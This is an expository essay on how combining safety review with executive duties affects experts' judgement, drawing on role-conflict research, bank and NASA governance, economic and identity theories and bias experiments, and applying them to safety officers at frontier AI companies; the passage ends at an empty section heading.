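# Safety experts in executive roles: what the conflict does to their judgement, and what it means for AI companies

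## Experts with executive authority: the roles and the problem

Organisations that run serious risks employ experts to judge those risks. Engineers look for the ways a machine can fail, senior doctors oversee the standard of care in a hospital, and risk officers limit how much a bank can lose. Some of these experts become executives and must then answer for cost, schedule or revenue as well as safety. People in management research, medicine and bank regulation have long asked how these added duties affect the experts' judgement. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same question, because some of the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release also help run the business.

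An engineer at a company that makes electric bicycles might test a new battery pack, think it could catch fire if water gets into the casing, and recommend holding the product back. If the company promotes her to head of product development a month later, her opinion of the casing carries more weight, since nothing ships without her signature. But she is also responsible for meeting the delivery date, and her bonus depends on it. If she then approves the unchanged battery, has she changed her mind about the casing, or only about what to do?

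### Role conflict

Organisational psychologists call her difficulty role conflict, which means that one person faces incompatible demands, so that meeting one makes it harder to meet another. Kahn and colleagues (1964) gave the idea its lasting form in *Organizational Stress*, where they treated a role as the set of expectations that other people direct at whoever holds a post. They called those people role senders, which explains the odd names of the four forms below. *Development of a Measure of Role Conflict*, a later study that built a questionnaire on the concept, started from these forms, and the bicycle engineer could face all of them.

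- Intersender conflict comes from different people. The head of sales wants the bicycle in the shops by May, and the head of the test laboratory wants three more months of water trials.
- Interrole conflict comes from two roles that one person holds at once. As safety reviewer she should look for reasons to stop the release; as head of product development she should get it out of the door.
- Person-role conflict sets the role against the holder's own standards. The job calls for her signature, and she has always refused to sign for a battery she would not charge in her own hallway.
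- Intrasender conflict comes from a single person whose demands do not fit together, such as a chief executive who tells her to skip no test and to move no date.

A post that covers both safety and delivery has interrole conflict built into it, however reasonable everyone involved may be. The engineer knows what everyone expects, so the problem is role conflict rather than role ambiguity. QIC-WD's *Role Stress*, a research summary from an American centre on workforce development, describes ambiguity as a lack of information and conflict as too much contradictory information.

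Psychologists have measured role conflict many times, mostly by asking employees about it. *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (Jackson and Schuler, 1985) pooled correlations from 96 articles on role conflict and role ambiguity. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 a perfect one. After corrections for statistical artefacts such as imperfect measurement, role conflict correlated at −0.48 with general job satisfaction, 0.43 with tension and anxiety, and 0.34 with the wish to leave. Its correlation with performance was −0.11 when other people rated the performance and 0.02 when the measures were objective, though the latter figure came from only three samples totalling 769 people.

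People in conflicting roles tend to be unhappy, but on these measures they do their jobs about as well as anyone else. A general performance score can miss the lapse that matters here, though, because an engineer who gives way on safety and ships on time may earn an excellent rating for it. It is also unclear whether the conflict causes the unhappiness. Most of the studies, as Jackson and Schuler point out, collected data at only one point in time, and tense or dissatisfied people may notice more conflict around them.

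Person-role conflict is probably the form closest to an expert's dilemma, but according to *Person/Role Conflict* (1981), researchers had rarely studied it separately from the other forms. It may also be hard to separate from them. The questionnaire study began with four forms, tried 96 questions on 65 people, and ended with 43 that fell into three interpretable groups.

### What the experts do and what they can stop

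A chief risk officer (CRO) is the executive responsible for measuring and limiting the risks that a bank or other firm takes. Bankers divide the control of risk into three lines. The first is the business itself, where the desk that makes a loan is responsible for its risk. The second includes the compliance department and the risk department, which the CRO runs. It sets limits and checks the first. The third is internal audit, which tests whether the arrangement works. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026), the current international guidance on how banks should govern themselves, requires the second line to be independent of the business units and to take no part in generating revenue. The CRO turns the board's appetite for risk into specific limits, watches for breaches, and challenges decisions that create material risk. The role carries considerable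 influence but no general power to forbid such decisions.

A medical director is a doctor with management authority in a hospital or a health insurer, but the two jobs are different. In a hospital, the medical director typically oversees the competence and conduct of other doctors and shares responsibility for budgets and waiting lists. They may be able to restrict a surgeon's practice or press for an unsafe unit to be closed. Researchers use the term "hybrid managers" for professionals who also manage other professionals and a budget. In an insurer, the medical director judges whether a treatment is medically necessary, and so whether the company will pay for it. A refusal often stops the treatment as well as the payment. Refusing saves the insurer money, so this doctor is under commercial pressure to say no, rather than yes like the bicycle engineer.

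Safety engineers work out how a system could fail, specify the tests and review the results. Some can only write a report, but others must sign off before work proceeds. NASA went further after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, when the accident board recommended an independent technical authority, a chain of command for engineering and safety that is separate from the project it checks. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) describes how the agency first proposed agency-wide "warrant holders" whom the projects would neither control nor fund, then dropped that system for one closer to what its Goddard centre already had. At Goddard, engineering and safety staff have funding and reporting lines separate from the project manager's.

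An engineer who loses an argument can also appeal to higher management. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, an older guide, describes a process in which the dissenter can have the objection recorded and get a specific decision, though it may still go against them. The separation between technical authority and programme management also has a limit, because one person near the top of any organisation has to be responsible for both. At NASA that person is the Administrator, who is in charge of the programmes and is also the source of technical authority, according to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*.

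Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose models. The head of safety at such a company runs teams that test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and design safeguards against them. Whether this person can stop a release depends on the company.

### Adviser, veto holder, combined role

These posts differ in what the holder may decide and what else the holder answers for. An adviser, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, gives a safety judgement but does not decide. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the group's advice similarly informs the company's written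 justification for accepting whatever risk remains.

A veto holder can stop a decision on safety grounds and has no commercial duty. The difference between vetoing and approving matters, as bank lending shows. Suppose a bank's chief risk officer (CRO) sits on the committee that approves large loans and votes for one. If the loan looks bad a year later, the CRO, whose job is to raise the alarm, must criticise a decision they voted for. The Basel Committee describes this problem and reports that some banks prefer to give the CRO only a veto, which lets the CRO block a loan without ever voting to approve one.

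Someone in a combined role is responsible for both safety and commercial or delivery goals. Bank regulators call this dual-hatting, and the Basel Committee says banks should not allow it. A chief operating officer or chief financial officer should not also serve as chief risk officer. The Committee makes an exception where a small bank cannot afford two people, provided the duties are compatible and do not weaken the bank's checks and balances.

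AI companies have been more relaxed about combining safety oversight with other executive roles. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, would take over from its chief technology officer as Responsible Scaling Officer, the person who oversees its policy on catastrophic risk. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, that officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may then develop or deploy. Also in July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over from OpenAI's departing head of safety.

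There is a serious case for combining the roles. An expert who is present when decisions are made learns of problems early, and colleagues find it harder to ignore someone with a budget and staff. Even the Basel Committee acknowledges that a chief risk officer on the loan committee gains useful information, and that moving staff between business and risk jobs can raise the standing of risk management, provided nobody oversees activities they used to run. The dispute is over whether these gains outweigh any harm that executive duties do to the expert's judgement.

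Actual posts do not always fit a single category. OpenAI describes its advisory group as a cross-functional group of company leaders, so some of its members may well be responsible for delivering products.

It also matters a great deal whom an expert reports to and who sets the expert's pay and tenure. If the head of sales can dismiss the bicycle engineer, her veto has little force beyond what the head of sales allows. The Basel Committee therefore wants the CRO to report directly to the board or its risk committee, and to be able to meet them without executive directors present. It says the board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's appointment, pay, budget and any dismissal. A bank that removes its CRO should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. These protections make it less risky for a CRO to say no, though they don't guarantee good judgement or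 courage.

### Three ways for the judgement to fail

Suppose the engineer's company ships the battery and a fire follows. There are several possible explanations, one of which is that promotion corrupted her judgement. An outsider who sees an expert in charge and a bad decision may well settle on that one.

After months of launch meetings, she may have sincerely come to believe that the casing is good enough. Or she may have changed only her decision, and signed despite still expecting fires because a delay would mean losing her bonus or her team losing their jobs. It's also possible that she never gave way. The chief executive may have overruled her, or a colleague may have classed the new casing as a minor revision that needed no safety review, so that she first heard of it from the newspapers.

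When the expert signs, the post has changed her. When colleagues overrule or bypass her, her judgement may be as good as ever, but the organisation is using her differently. These cases are hard to tell apart from outside. Economic models of incentives and psychological theories of identity give competing explanations of how a new post could change a belief or a decision. People still argue over whether the engineering executive who dropped his objection to launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had changed his belief or only his decision.

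The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can be useless against another. Secure pay and tenure help an expert who is afraid to give the right answer, but not one who has sincerely come to believe the wrong one. That case calls for a second opinion from someone with no stake in the launch. A veto protects an expert from being overruled, but only on decisions that are referred to the veto holder.

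A change of mind is not always a failure either. As head of product development, the engineer may learn that the supplier has already fitted a better seal. She may also be right to ship a battery that she knows carries some risk, since every battery carries some and somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. It would be a failure if the delivery date rather than evidence changed her belief, or if she accepted a risk that she would have rejected if safety were her only responsibility. The second kind of failure depends on what she would have decided in a different role, which is a large part of why the question is so hard to study.

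### Selection effects

Even a clear difference in judgement between experts with executive duties and experts without them may be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who is chosen for a post and not from what the post does to them. Suppose ten engineers review the same borderline design and four would pass it. The company promotes two of those four. A researcher who arrives afterwards finds that both managers would pass the design, but only two of the remaining eight engineers would. It looks as though management makes people lenient, even though nobody has changed their mind.

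Departures can have the same effect as promotions. If the strictest managers resign after losing a few arguments, those who stay will look as if they have softened. The bias can also run the other way. After a scare, a bank may hire an especially strict CRO, and a simple comparison would then link strict CROs with risky banks.

Kahn and colleagues' 1964 book divided the predictors of role stress into personal, interpersonal and organisational ones, according to Newton and Keenan's *Role stress reexamined*, which tested this scheme on young professional engineers. If some of the strain comes from the person, two people in the same combined role may experience different amounts of conflict, and those who feel it least may be the most likely to accept the job.

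Researchers have two main ways around the problem. They can assign roles at random, which is feasible in a laboratory but almost never in a company, or they can follow the same people from before a promotion to after it. The second approach rules out fixed differences between people, but the company may still have promoted someone whose views were already shifting. Whether the company changed a cautious engineer or picked a lenient one matters for preventing another bicycle fire, because rewriting the duties of the post will not help much if the trouble lies in how the company fills it.

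## Theories of how authority changes an expert's judgement

Suppose the bicycle engineer was as cautious as her colleagues when the company promoted her, and something about the new job later led her to ship the battery. Economists mostly explain such a change by what she stands to gain or lose, and psychologists by how she sees herself or the choice in front of her. A rival theory from management research predicts that promoting her would improve the company's decisions.

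### One launch, two explanations

The engineer puts the chance of failure at 3%. A failure would cost the firm 100 and a delay would cost it 2. Launching would therefore cost the firm 3 on average, so it should delay. It should delay at any risk above 2%.

She would personally lose only 5 from a failure, perhaps because others would share the blame, and 0.2 in bonus from a delay. She still believes the risk is 3%, so she would lose 0.15 on average by launching, which is less than she would lose by delaying, and she launches. She would do the same at any risk below 4%, so her interests conflict with the firm's whenever the risk is between 2% and 4%.

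Now suppose that her estimate has slipped to 1% after months of launch meetings, with no new evidence. Launching seems to cost the firm 1 on average, against 2 for a delay, so launching looks better. An engineer who cared only about the firm would make the same mistake with that estimate.

If she still believes the risk is 3%, the firm can fix the problem by changing her stakes. If she lost only 0.1 from a delay, she would choose to delay, because her expected loss from launching would be 0.15. The firm could also ask her for an estimate and let someone without a bonus at stake decide. Neither remedy works if she believes the risk is 1%. Her expected loss from launching is then 0.05, which is less than 0.1, so she would launch, and so would anyone who relied on her estimate. In that case, the firm needs a new estimate from someone who has stayed out of the launch meetings.

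The firm may find it hard to tell which remedy it needs, since an engineer who believes the risk is 3% can write down 1% to justify her decision. A fire would not settle the question either, because a launch with a true risk of 1% will still go wrong one time in a hundred. *Risk Management Failures* (Stulz, 2022) distinguishes flawed risk assessments from decisions that were reasonable when a firm made them but lost money anyway.

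If she had no stake in the delivery date, she would lose 5 from a failure and nothing from a delay, so her best choice would be to block every launch with any risk at all.

### Incentives

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models an employee who divides their attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a plan to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

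In the model, employees on a fixed salary willingly do a certain amount of work and will divide it however the employer likes. If two tasks are equally tiring per hour and the employer can measure only one of them, any bonus for that task leads employees to stop working on the other. When the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed salary with no bonus.

In a less extreme version the tasks compete only partly, and the best bonus rate is proportional to

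B₁ − B₂ × s

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and s is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. Say that an extra hour spent on meeting the delivery date is worth 10 to the bicycle company, an extra hour spent looking for unknown faults is worth 15, and each hour gained on delivery takes 0.8 hours from the search for faults. The result is 10 − 12 = −2, so the company should not pay a delivery bonus.

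The model's prediction depends more on pay than on job title. A delivery bonus should reduce the open-ended search for faults, which is hard to measure, more than it reduces the number of completed test reports. The effect should be much smaller in a combined role on a flat salary. Although the model concerns effort, it also suggests how pay could alter beliefs, because an engineer who searches less will find fewer faults and may then honestly report a low risk.

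The other remedy is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who can split tasks freely between two people should give one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives only for the second person. Safety review and delivery would then usually be separate jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that some work cannot be split this way, since a worker paid by the piece may always be able to work faster by taking less care.

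Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave a different reason for separation, which is that a single investigator may not look for evidence on both sides of a question. Suppose a firm plans to launch in June and wants to hear of any good reason to go earlier or later. It rewards its investigator only if the plan changes, and a search in either direction has a 60% chance of finding something. Searching in one direction therefore gives the investigator a 60% chance of a reward. Searching in both takes more work and lowers the chance to 48%, because two opposing findings cancel out and the launch stays in June. Two investigators, each assigned one direction and rewarded if the date moves that way, can both have reason to search.

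The drawback of using advocates is that each has reason to withhold evidence that helps the other side, so someone else must hear both and decide. However, *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper that also considers contracts that pay for the information itself, finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones. If this line of theory is right, separate safety and delivery staff should find more evidence on both sides than one person responsible for both.

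*Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a trader who chooses between two assets and a risk manager who can refuse the choice. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, so the trader leans towards the riskier asset even when the evidence favours the other. Although separating the two roles can fail, an independent risk manager can correct this bias without refusing often, because a trader who expects a refusal will often choose the better asset in the first place.

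This protection weakens if the risk manager gains more from the riskier asset. Suppose the safer asset has a 70% chance of paying off and the riskier one 30%, and that a risk manager who would gain equally from either approves the safer one 70% of the time and the riskier one 30%. The trader earns money only if her asset is approved and then pays off, which has a 49% chance for the safer asset and a 9% chance for the riskier one. She will pick the safer asset unless success with the riskier one would earn her more than 5.4 times as much. If the risk manager's reward from the riskier asset doubles, its chance of approval rises to 60% and the trader's chance of earning money from it rises to 18%. She will then prefer the riskier asset if success with it would earn her more than 2.7 times as much as success with the safer one.

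A risk manager's independence therefore fails more easily when the manager shares in the profits, when traders' pay rises more steeply with success, or when the assets become riskier. It can also fail through side payments, such as a well-paid job on the trading side for a lenient risk manager. So an expert who hopes to be promoted into the business may have a conflict of interest well before the promotion.

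Landier and colleagues also find that a bank can restore the trader's discipline by charging more for capital when the evidence is against an asset. This works less well when the evidence is poor or when market prices understate the risk.

*Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, by the same three economists, models a benefit and a drawback of independence, with one person choosing projects and another carrying them out. When their preferences differ, the organisation makes better use of information, but the person doing the work is less motivated. The paper concludes that disagreement is most worthwhile when uncertainty is high and information is useful.

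### Identity

These economic models assume that the expert wants the same things before and after promotion. In identity theory, by contrast, people have several identities, such as engineer, manager and parent, and judge a situation by the standards of whichever is most prominent at the time.

Gunz and Gunz (2019), in *Ethical Challenges in the Role of In-House Counsel*, apply the theory to professionals who work outside professional firms. A company's lawyer may see herself first as a lawyer and ask what her profession requires, or first as an employee and ask what a good employee would do. The engineer could shift from the first view to the second without feeling that she had given anything up.

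In the survey behind this argument, 484 Canadian in-house lawyers placed themselves on a scale between professional and organisational identities. Half chose the midpoint, a third the professional end and 17% the organisational end. The lawyers then chose between two lawful responses to each of several dilemmas. In one, senior executives habitually made racist remarks in private. The organisational response was to advise them, in an unrecorded talk, to keep the remarks private. The professional response was to warn them formally that the matter would go to the board if nothing changed. Where lawyers placed themselves on the scale predicted which responses they preferred.

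Lawyers who spent more time on non-legal work were more likely to claim the organisational identity, as were those who feared the company would outsource their jobs. Gunz and Gunz conclude that closer involvement in running the company has the same effect. But they also report that lawyers with more non-legal work felt more isolated from strategic decisions, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. They make few claims about causes, and the pattern could be a selection effect.

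The theory would explain why employed professionals report surprisingly little role conflict. Someone who has stopped asking what her profession requires has no conflict to report. If so, a company that surveys its safety executives and finds them untroubled should not be very reassured. But Gunz and Gunz also consider other explanations, including that professionals are skilled at balancing the two sets of duties and that managers avoid bringing lawyers anything the lawyers might object to.

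Identity theory predicts that an expert's judgement will become more managerial as management takes up more of her working day, even if her pay stays flat. It also predicts that reminding her of her profession will change her judgement, which researchers can test by experiment. But the professional identity may not always be the safer one. Ethical Systems' *Professionalism and Ethics* describes work by the psychologist Maryam Kouchaki suggesting that an emphasis on being a professional can make unethical behaviour more likely, perhaps because professionals already think of themselves as objective.

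Pay and identity may also be connected. Wilkinson's *Why professionals do things counter to their professional values, ethics & beliefs* summarises an argument by the organisation researchers Mats Alvesson and André Spicer that professionals come to judge their own worth by management's performance measures. An engineer might at first meet delivery targets to earn a bonus, and later see meeting them as part of being a good engineer.

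### Framing

An expert could keep her professional identity and still not notice when a decision bears on it. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, argue that people can lose sight of the ethical side of a decision and act in their own interest while believing they have kept to their principles. They identify four things that contribute to this self-deception, all of which are easy to imagine at the bicycle company.

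- Euphemisms make the harm less vivid, as when a battery fire becomes a "thermal event".
- Small steps hide a large change. Having accepted a slightly damp casing in March, the engineer finds a slightly damper one normal in April.
- Mistakes about causes move the responsibility elsewhere, perhaps to riders who leave their bicycles in the rain.
- She can see the decision only from her own position, which makes her own bias hard to notice.

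Moore and Loewenstein (2004) argue in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* that self-interest works automatically and often unconsciously, whereas working out one's duties to other people tends to take deliberate thought. This could explain how an estimate slips from 3% to 1% without the engineer deciding to lower it. If they are right, telling her to ignore her bonus will do little good, because she does not know how much it affects her estimate.

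Fading need not change the estimate, though. The engineer might still believe the risk is 3%, but budget for it as a warranty expense, as if it were just another business cost. A second opinion on the number would not help then, and somebody would have to ask separately whether it is acceptable for the company to expose its customers to that risk.

The theory's distinctive prediction is that the same person, with the same pay and evidence, will decide differently when people describe the decision differently. *It's Just Business* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, 2022) found in experiments that whether people saw a choice as a matter of business or ethics affected their willingness to misrepresent facts. The theory also implies that a small fine for skipping a safety test could backfire if managers come to see the test as something they can pay to avoid. *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames,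 and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) found in earlier experiments that people cooperated less under weak penalties than under none.

### The case for experts in charge

The management researcher Amanda Goodall argues that experts are better than professional managers at leading other experts. A leader who has done the work understands which problems are serious, can tell good staff from bad, and has credibility with the people who report to her. At the bicycle company, a technician with a worrying test result might take it to a former engineer sooner than to a former head of sales, and the engineer would need less persuading. If Goodall is right, organisations led by experts should outperform those led by general managers, most of all where the work is highly technical.

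Experts who stay outside management may also miss important information. Gunz and Gunz warn that a legal department that behaves like a separate law firm may not understand what is happening in the company. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The Tournament of Influence* argues that insiders' access to information gives them opportunities to prevent wrongdoing that outsiders never hear about.

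Goodall's theory is compatible with most of the others because it compares an expert with a non-expert in the same leadership job, while the theories of incentives, identity and framing compare an expert who has commercial duties with one who does not. An engineer could easily run product development better than a salesman would and still judge the battery less well than she did in the test laboratory. In that case the company should promote her and have someone else review the battery.

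The main disagreement is about whether information or independence is scarcer. Combining the expert and executive roles should help if the biggest danger is that decision-makers don't hear about faults or don't understand them. It should do harm if decision-makers already know about the faults and have reasons to play them down.

### Predictions for the three kinds of post

The predictions below assume that the adviser and the veto holder have no pay or career prospects tied to delivery.

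| Theory | Adviser | Veto holder | Combined role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Looks hard for faults, if anyone acts on the advice | Blocks too much, if blamed for failures but not for delays | Launches at risks the firm should refuse, and neglects safety work that nobody measures |
| Identity | Judges as a safety professional | Judges as a safety professional | Judges more like a manager as management work grows |
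| Framing | Sees a safety question | Sees a safety question, unless approval becomes a formality | Sees a business question in which safety is one of the costs |
| Expert leadership | Hears of problems late and is easy to ignore | Is hard to ignore, but sees only what others refer | Hears of problems early and understands them |

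## Experiments on role and judgement

The best test of these predictions would be to promote engineers at random and see whether they began to approve batteries that their former colleagues would reject, but no company seems to have tried this. Psychologists have instead given people a role for a short time, or taken people who hold two jobs and reminded them of one. They assign the roles or reminders at random, which rules out selection effects.

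### Engineers who are also managers

Leavitt, Reynolds and colleagues (2012), in *Different hats, different obligations*, came closest to the bicycle engineer's situation. They studied people with two occupations, including engineer-managers and army medics, who are both soldiers and carers. Their version of identity theory holds that each occupation has its own moral obligations, and that a person's surroundings can make either set more prominent in their mind. Some obligations are absolute, such as never signing for a test nobody ran, while others depend on a relationship, such as loyalty to an employer.

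Leavitt and colleagues tested the theory in one field study and two experiments, and found that the obligations attached to an occupation influenced moral judgements as they had predicted. The engineer might therefore answer a question about the casing one way in a design review and another way in a launch meeting the same afternoon, even though neither her pay nor the evidence had changed.

This claim is narrower than saying that promotion corrupts people, because it covers only what the engineer thinks she ought to do. Her estimate of the fire risk may or may not change too. The claim also suggests that she would still have her older outlook, and that something could prompt her to return to it.

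### Experts who work for one side

Courts use forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous an offender is. When each side hires an expert, each expert's scores tend to favour the side that hired them. This doesn't by itself show that being hired changes an expert's judgement, since lawyers can look for experts who already lean their way.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested for bias without letting lawyers choose the experts. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same files on two standard risk instruments, and misled some into thinking that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest of the gaps between the two groups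 was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap of that size would mean that a randomly chosen expert from the prosecution group gave a higher score than one from the defence group about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. Murrie and colleagues attribute the effect to some of the experts rather than all of them.

The researchers later sent the experts their scores for comparison, and the experts still did not think of themselves as biased, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Doctors may also fail to see their own bias. Medical Xpress (2012) describes research in which physicians showed motivated bias when they assessed policies meant to regulate their own conflicts of interest, and financial planners showed the same bias more strongly. A company probably shouldn't rely on its safety executive to tell it whether she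 is compromised, or let her write the rules on her own independence.

Auditors also favour whoever hires them, though less strongly. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five difficult cases in which the accounting standards had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%, a difference of two approvals for every five auditors. When the auditors gave their own figures, the same tendency was too weak to be statistically significant. Years of experience made no difference, although most of these auditors were young.

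A line of text about who had hired the auditors shifted their answers, even though they had reason to be on their guard. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The experimenters changed only whom these experts thought they were working for. None of the experts also had a product to ship, so the results are at least as relevant to reporting lines as to combined roles. A safety adviser who has no delivery target but answers to the head of sales is in much the same position as a psychologist working for the defence.

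### What people privately believe

An auditor who approves doubtful accounts may believe they are accurate, or may only be trying to please the client. Moore and colleagues ran two further experiments to distinguish these explanations, each with 112 members of the public, mostly in their twenties. They put people in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and gave everyone the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their own side in a report that both sides could read.

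Each agent then wrote a second valuation that only the experimenters would see. The experimenters asked for as impartial a figure as possible and paid the agent $3 for coming within $3 million of the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance, which was $14 million. An agent who had only been arguing a case now had a financial reason to drop it.

The agents mostly failed to do this. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. In the second, the figures were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Working briefly for one side had changed what people thought the company was worth, or at least they could no longer make a neutral estimate.

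Pay explained little of this bias. In the first experiment, some agents received a flat $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some hoped the client would reward them with more business. Private valuations did not differ significantly between these groups, and even agents on the flat fee leaned towards their clients, though they had nothing to gain. A purely economic account of bias does not easily explain this. But it is weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, because only about nine agents had each combination of client and pay, and only a few dollars were at stake. A bonus worth half a year's salary might have a much larger effect.

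The second experiment varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them, and some chatted with them for a few minutes first. On average, agents who never met their clients leaned towards them by $1.4 million and the other agents by $3.5 million, but there were so few agents that the difference may be due to chance.

Agents also underestimated how much their role had shifted their private figures. Buyers' agents in the first experiment thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.13 million, but their figures were on average $4.2 million below the professors'. In the second experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

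The bicycle engineer's estimate could slip from 3% to 1% in the same way. If she presents the launch plan to the board on Monday and signs the safety assessment on Wednesday, she does what the agents did, in the same order. Having her work out her own figure before she sees the team's may not help. Half the auditors worked out the right accounting before they judged the company's version, and the order made no significant difference. An estimate from before she joined the launch team might be more useful, but nobody in these experiments gave an estimate before taking on their role.

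### When a penalty becomes a price

Taking a side can change how an expert sees a decision, and the rules around the decision may do so too. Tenbrunsel and Messick ran three studies of situations in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. They found less cooperation under weak penalties than under none. The second study suggested that this was because penalties made people more inclined to see the decision as a business one rather than an ethical one, so they asked whether selfishness was worth the penalty instead of whether it was acceptable.

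Penalties do not always work this way. In an experiment on conservation, people under a formal system of sanctions felt guiltier when they didn't cooperate and disapproved more of others who didn't. The effect may depend on whether people see the penalty as a fee or as condemnation. They are presumably more likely to see a fine as a fee if it is small enough to budget for.

### Bankers and the coin toss

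The best-known experiment on professional identity is about honesty. For *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked one group seven questions about their jobs, a kind of reminder psychologists call priming, and asked the other group seven questions about unrelated things, such as how much television they watched. Everybody then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, with about $20 at stake on each toss.

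Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but an honest group should report winning about half its tosses. The bankers who had answered questions about television reported winning 51.6%. Those who had answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2%, the rate expected if they had reported about 16% of their losing tosses as wins. Cohn and colleagues estimate that 26% of the bankers in this second group cheated. Reminders of work had no significant effect on 133 people from other industries, and questions about banking had no significant effect on 222 students.

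About half the bankers worked in support units, which included risk management and human resources. The reminder seemed to affect them as much as it affected the traders and asset managers, so a bank's culture may influence its risk department even though that department doesn't generate the profits. But each group had only around thirty people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. In a summary, the University of Zurich (2014) adds that 80 employees of other banks gave statistically similar results, but cautions that this is not enough evidence to condemn the whole industry.

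*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the coin toss with bankers and other professionals in several parts of the world. The table compares their results with those of the original bankers.

| Group | People | Wins in ten tosses, no reminder | Wins in ten tosses, reminded of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers, original study | 128 | 5.16 | 5.82 |
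| Bankers, Asia Pacific | 620 | 5.30 | 5.40 |
| Bankers, Middle East | 148 | 5.49 | 5.69 |
| Employees outside banking, Asia Pacific | 242 | 5.48 | 5.85 |
| Financial regulators, Middle East | 67 | 5.11 | 5.03 |
| Financial regulators, Europe | 205 | 5.26 | 5.22 |

Only the original study found a statistically significant effect. In the Asia Pacific, the reminder had a larger effect on people outside banking than on bankers, the reverse of the original pattern, but both changes could have been due to chance.

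A real effect of around 0.2 wins would fit both sets of results, so they are less contradictory than they look. That effect is much smaller than the increase of 0.66 wins that made the original study famous, but the study's sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from almost nothing to about 1.3. For the Asia Pacific bankers, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.4.

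The Middle Eastern result is hard to interpret because the reminder may not have worked. In the original study, bankers reminded of their jobs were more likely to complete word fragments with banking terms. In the Middle East they were not, possibly because the fragments were badly chosen. Many people completed the one meant to suggest "broker" as "cooker", a local word for a stove. A similar check suggested that the reminder did work on the Asia Pacific bankers, who still reported hardly any more wins, so their result is stronger evidence against the original finding.

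It also matters which banks agreed to take part. Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. Many of the institutions worried about what the study might find, and Rahwan and colleagues expect that only banks with a sound culture took part. The original researchers agreed that banks with a history of misconduct were less likely to volunteer, and pointed out that their own study used a bank involved in trading and investment. The effect could therefore exist in some banks but not others, and neither the replication nor any other study that needs a bank's permission can rule that out.

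### How much weight a reminder can bear

Leavitt and colleagues also relied on bringing an occupation to mind, but they measured moral judgement rather than cheating, and their participants belonged to both occupations. The coin-toss experiments therefore do not refute their result. Confidence in this kind of result should still be fairly low, because in six large projects that repeated published psychology experiments, only 90 of 190 attempts produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Leavitt's study.

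Related experiments disagree. *When You Think of and Identify Yourself as a Nurse* (2024) reports that using scrambled sentences to make participants think about nursing made them favour moral rules more and weigh consequences less. In an online experiment with 134 American advertising practitioners, professional identity did not significantly predict moral reasoning, although reminding participants of that identity affected men and women differently. Maryam Kouchaki's work suggests that an emphasis on being a professional can make unethical behaviour more likely. Companies therefore have very little evidence that reminding a safety executive that they are an engineer, for example on an approval form, would keep them honest.

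A reminder that has no effect doesn't disprove the identity theory either. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that the Middle Eastern regulators may have had their profession in mind with or without the reminder. Someone who spends all day on budgets and delivery dates hardly needs a reminder to think like a manager. Her job could have changed her judgement a great deal, and this kind of experiment would still show no effect.

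The studies of forensic experts and agents are more persuasive because they used a less subtle intervention, assigning people a side to work for. This is also much closer to what happens when a company gives an engineer a launch to deliver.

### An hour in a role, years in a post

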